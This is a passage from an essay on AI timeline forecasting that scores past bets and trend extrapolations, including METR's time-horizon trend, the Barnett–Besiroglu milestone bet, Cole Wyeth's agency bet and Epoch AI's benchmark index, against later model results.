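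Counting how often judges prefer the new sample gives a number again, but that number doesn't measure how much better the sample is. Lewis imagines Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will choose her almost every time, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose her only slightly more often than Bob. Her chance of being chosen depends on how well the employer judges, even though her lead is the same.

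Lewis thinks money is the least bad general measure. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, though not how much more capable the new model is. Economic measures are also easier to care about. A doubling of unemployment would clearly matter, but it is unclear whether an ECI of 300 would.

Revenue and capability can still change at different rates. As the leading time horizon rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies went from finding that AI slowed programmers by around 20% to finding that it sped them up by at most around 20%. But several programmers told Lewis that they no longer write code by hand, and the time-horizon trend shows no sudden change when they stopped. Competition can also lower prices while models improve, so a company's revenue may understate what its models can do.

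A meaningful unit doesn't make a trend safe to extrapolate, either. Revenue is measured in dollars and has a true zero, but one of Lewis's commenters calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. Unemployment and productivity are less prone to such absurd results, but they lag behind AI progress. By the time AI's effect on them is clear, a safety researcher who needed several years of warning will have lost most of that time.

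## How have the three kinds of forecast fared?

Most timeline forecasts are for dates that haven't arrived, but we can now check a few bets and trend lines against results. So far, people who extended a trend in test results have usually been more accurate than people who expected AI to stall, though AI has mostly improved faster than the trends predicted. There is much less evidence about the events forecasters ultimately care about.

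### A bet on seven milestones

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet against this view. They named seven milestones and bet that AI would reach no more than one of them by a set date. Tomás B. took the bet with a deadline of 1 January 2026, with each side staking $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took it with a deadline of 1 January 2030, staking $1,500 against their $500.

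The 2026 bet made sense for Barnett and Besiroglu only if they thought they had at least a 50% chance of winning. A 25% chance was enough for the 2030 bet, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose.

| Milestone | Outcome by 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Reached |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Reached in July 2025 |
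| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Reached on average, but less clear for each of the 57 subjects |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Probably reached, though developers had mostly moved on to newer tests |
| A training run using 10^30 operations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | Unclear |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at about human speed | Not reached |
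| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not reached |

A strict judge could dispute some of these. For example, the rules excluded models that had trained on the test questions, and one commenter pointed to evidence that this had happened with MATH. But both men gave up long before the deadline. Barnett did so in March 2023, when he thought he hadn't lost yet but almost certainly would, and Besiroglu followed that December. By February 2025, their chance of winning the 2026 bet was 8% on Manifold's market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

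Barnett's explanation of his mistake is more useful than the result. The best MATH score was 6.9% when he made the bet, and Google's Minerva passed 50% less than three months later. He then downloaded the problems and found that many of them only required putting numbers into a formula. The 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model, so the benchmark looked much harder than it was. He concluded that he had chosen most of the milestones carelessly, and that extending past trends would have shown he was likely to lose.

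He still thought they had been right about the dishes, and the two milestones that AI clearly missed both involve the physical world. Over two years, his median forecast for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for the target he cared about most, AI that radically transforms human life, moved from about 2070 to 2047. He kept it that late partly because he thought regulation or war could cause long delays.

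Professional forecasters had underestimated progress on the same tests. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley asked forecasters to predict the best scores as of June 2022. They expected about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, but the actual scores were about 50% and 68%. They hadn't expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025.

Forecasts for single benchmarks can also be too high. In April 2025, *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year. By December, the best score was only about 81%. Kokotajlo said that month that progress had been somewhat but not dramatically slower than in the scenario.

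### The time-horizon trend

The seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper dates from March 2025, so it can now be checked against later models. METR predicted, in a summary reproduced on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, that "in under a decade" agents would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. It gave no probability. The paper also noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but that estimate was based on only six models.

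The table projects both rates forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. For the faster rate, it assumes the horizon doubles every four months.

| Model | Released | If doubling every 7 months | If doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
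| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 7.1 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.7 hours | 10 hours | 16 hours or more |

The headline seven-month rate was much too slow, while the tentative four-month rate did well until 2026. Part of the later gap may come from the new tasks METR introduced in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If they raised Opus 4.6's horizon by the same proportion, it would have been 7.7 hours on the old tasks. That is close to the four-month forecast and still more than twice the seven-month forecast.

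This success depends on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have trained on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. The trend also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon had returned to its earlier, slower growth after OpenAI's o3, even as the 50% horizon jumped.

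People who knew the data well also guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, which she soon judged too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In an informal poll of METR's staff, described on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, the average chance of passing 16 hours by the end of 2026 was 68%, and of passing 32 hours, 29%. Mythos Preview probably passed 16 hours in May. The 32-hour question may never be properly answered, because METR's tasks at the time couldn't measure horizons that long. The staff had foreseen this problem and put the chance of an ambiguous result at roughly 40%.

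METR's prediction about tasks that take days or weeks came true early for at least one kind of work, in one year when METR had allowed almost ten. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing software projects that would take people months or years. In March 2026, its author estimated a horizon of at least a month for certain software tasks whose results are easy to check. That doesn't show that AI could do a large fraction of all software tasks that take days or weeks.

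### The bet about agency

Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, based his doubts on a missing ability, agency, by which he roughly meant getting things done instead of just knowing things. In 2025, he argued that LLMs were very bad at it. He said that Claude had made terrible decisions when it ran a small vending machine business, and that no LLM had finished a *Pokémon* game unless people adapted the supporting software along the way. He thought AI was improving most slowly at the tasks that required the most agency.

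Wyeth bet Kokotajlo that METR would not measure a time horizon of eight hours or more by 2027. He expected progress to stall between four and 16 hours, because longer problems would require AI to build up a detailed understanding of them. One commenter replied that this might be true of people but that an LLM could perhaps adapt a solution it had already seen. Wyeth said he could see the bet going either way. Kokotajlo said his timelines would lengthen significantly if horizons fell behind the trend, and Wyeth said he would become very worried that AGI was near if they kept up with it.

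Wyeth conceded after METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. He had thought for a couple of months that he would lose, but the score still surprised him. Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to GiveDirectly, a charity.

Wyeth now thinks very short timelines are more likely than not, though he still gives some weight to much later dates. He had underestimated how far reasoning models could improve, and he came to believe that AI companies can reliably turn money into new capabilities. He also decided to work on research that would produce results sooner. He said the bet was not the main reason for any of this.

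Wyeth kept some of his views. He had predicted that it would be hard to build models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, and he thought this prediction had held up. When he doubted his position but had not yet conceded, he still considered long series of decisions, as in *Pokémon*, to be by far AI's biggest weakness. He also thought LLMs had not yet produced any very convincing original insights.

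The bet is good evidence against a stall in software tasks that a computer can score. It is weaker evidence about agency in general, since METR's tasks include no shops or video games. Another participant in the 2025 discussion could imagine AI passing METR's eight-hour tasks within 21 months, but he didn't expect it to reliably produce a day's work in a real software job. AI passed the eight-hour mark about a year earlier than he had allowed for. The rest of his prediction now looks wrong for a lot of programming, though it is partly defensible because he said "reliably" and Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

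### Other predictions about missing abilities

In 2013, the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne tried to estimate which jobs computers could take over. They assumed that a computer can do a task only if a programmer can write rules for every situation that might arise. Deep learning soon proved this wrong, because a neural network can learn a task from examples even if nobody can write down the rules.

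Wyeth made a similar mistake about mathematics. In 2025, he claimed that LLMs had never had an original insight, and said that an LLM proof of a conjecture that interested mathematicians would refute the claim. That September, he thought he might not be able to reasonably defend the claim again. LLMs produced several such proofs in 2026.

A more limited prediction from the same discussion has done better. A commenter expected LLMs to become good at proving and disproving conjectures, but not at coming up with new mathematical concepts. The first half came true within a year, and the second has roughly held so far. The main possible exception is the method for primitive sets described earlier.

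In 2025, Benson-Tilsen also disagreed with Wyeth about agency. He didn't think agency was a strong sign of approaching AGI, and he expected further training to bring some fairly easy gains. He wrote that he wouldn't be very surprised if AI soon drove cars or did jobs like managing vending machines. The rapid improvement of coding agents fits his view much better than Wyeth's. Wyeth's loss is therefore evidence against Wyeth's theory of what AI lacks, but Benson-Tilsen can accept the result without changing his own theory.

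The predictions that failed named something definite that AI would have to do. Most of those that have survived are about new concepts, and people find it hard to agree on what counts as a new concept. Survival is therefore weaker evidence for them than it would be for a prediction about a test score.

### The benchmark average

Ho and colleagues tested their method by fitting a line to the record scores up to the start of September 2024 and extending it for a year. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before the first reasoning models appeared. The forecast was slightly too low, and every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model.

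The miss looks bigger if the forecast extends the trend from before April 2024, when the record score was rising by about 0.35 units a year. Extending that rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.81 in June 2024 gives 2.2 for August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 2.65. The difference of about 0.45 units is close to ten months of progress at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues used in their forecast.

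That forecast has done well so far. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year, and the older rate is about 8. The table projects both rates from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 and compares them with the index as it stood in September 2026.

| Model | Released | At 13 points a year | At 8 points a year | Actual score (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.5 | 153 | 155.1 (153.0 to 157.2) |
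| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159 | 156 | 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 | 157 | 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) |

All three models scored above the faster line, by at most about two and a half months of progress. The test is imperfect because Epoch AI has since added benchmarks and changed its statistical method. It also covers less than a year of a three-year forecast.

The conversion from scores to time horizons did reasonably well too. If the record had risen exactly as forecast, the formula would have given a horizon of about eight hours in February 2026 and nearly 12 in April. METR estimated 12 hours and at least 16 for the best models in those months. The benchmark average did much better than METR's seven-month trend and about as well as the four-month one. But Ho and colleagues had the advantage of making their forecast late in 2025, when they could already see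 the effect of reasoning models.

### The 2016 table

A trend can be accurate and still miss new kinds of ability. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an essay for Epoch AI, reproduces a table of what AI could do from a 2016 magazine article by the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The table doesn't mention answering questions, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important by 2025. Someone who had extended the 2016 list would have predicted improvements in the abilities already on it and missed these five.

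Erdil thinks economists still make this mistake. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He started from an estimate that LLMs could affect 20% of work and assumed that automation would be worth the cost for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. Cutting the cost of those tasks by 15% raises their productivity by about 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is roughly 0.8%. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for better LLMs, but not for AI that learns to do things LLMs can't do at all.

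The table is weaker evidence than it appears. Ng was describing the AI of 2016, not predicting the AI of 2025, so his statement isn't a failed forecast. But the objection is a serious problem for forecasts based on a list of tasks, since nobody can plot a trend for an ability that AI doesn't have yet. An index of benchmarks can include a new ability only once a test for it exists and models start to score above zero. Concept-based forecasts can also fail. Erdil treats Frey and Osborne's claim as an extrapolation from the software of their day, but it was also a claim about what computers fundamentally lack.

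For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil would reason from the human brain. He lists four things that should be enough to match it:

1. about 10^15 operations per second while running
2. about 10^24 operations for training, roughly what a brain performs by the age of 30
3. as much data as a person encounters
4. a good enough learning algorithm

Erdil thinks AI developers already have everything they need for most tasks except the algorithm. Evolution found one, and physical limits imply that its search used less than 10^45 operations. AI developers have used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. Erdil assumes that the amount they need is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10^30 and 10^45 on a logarithmic scale. Their total should grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 factors of ten in that range. That gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to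 10% to allow for errors in the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The result depends heavily on the two ends of the range. With a starting point of 10^26, the chance before halving falls to 16%. If evolution's search was equivalent to only 10^40 operations, the chance rises to 30%. We also can't score the forecast until 2030. The method wouldn't have filled the gaps in the 2016 table, because it gives a probability for human-level AI and doesn't cover image generation or programming.

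Erdil's method makes one prediction that is already testable. He expected AI to match people first where it has plenty of data and where evolution gave people no special advantage, so it should match them at scientific reasoning before movement and perception. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this, as does the fact that no robot can yet reliably put away the dishes. AI was already improving quickly at mathematics when he wrote, so he deserves only some credit.

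Older forecasts of both kinds are still unresolved. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the growth of computer hardware and predicted human-level AI in 2029. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked experts how far AI had come in 20 years, and their answers implied that human-level AI was at least a century away. Kurzweil's date looks much more plausible today. Still, Erdil agrees that extending trends is often more reliable for predicting how fast AI will improve at things it can already do, and most of the forecasts that people can score predict that kind of improvement.

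### Why the comparison is weak

Few forecasts have been scored, and they aren't independent. METR's seven-month trend, the September 2024 test and Wyeth's bet were all wrong in the same direction, partly because of reasoning models. A forecaster could have beaten all three by predicting that one development, without having a better method in general.

People also choose which forecasts to remember after they know the results. A bet that someone lost badly makes a better story than a vague prediction that was roughly right. A market price can also mislead if it was recorded after traders learned the result. A snapshot of Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* shows a 92% chance of 8 to 16 hours, the correct range, and almost no chance of anything shorter, so the traders had probably already seen METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. One trader had called six to eight hours the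 obvious choice on current trends.

The forecasts that are easiest to score also favor benchmarks. Barnett and Besiroglu chose benchmarks because people who disagreed about almost everything else could accept them as markers, but Barnett still saw a huge gap between good scores and a large effect on the economy. Similarly, *broad timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people might keep 1% of remote jobs for humans for legal or personal reasons. That would delay a target of "all remote jobs", but we would learn nothing important about AI from the delay.

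Very few forecasts of the final targets are close to coming due. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition included matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. AI has since come impressively close to that standard in mathematics, and perhaps reached it, but that is only one discipline. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026.

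In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll $60,000 against $240,000 that output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The odds imply a 20% chance. The bet concerns something people care about, but it could take seven years to settle.

Even then, one result might not tell us much. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030 and another gives it 1%, roughly the figures that Demski and Benson-Tilsen ended up with. If AGI arrives by then, the first forecaster will have given that outcome 30 times the probability that the second did. If it doesn't, that would be only weak evidence for the second forecaster's view, because the second will have given that outcome 99% and the first 70%, a ratio of about 1.4.
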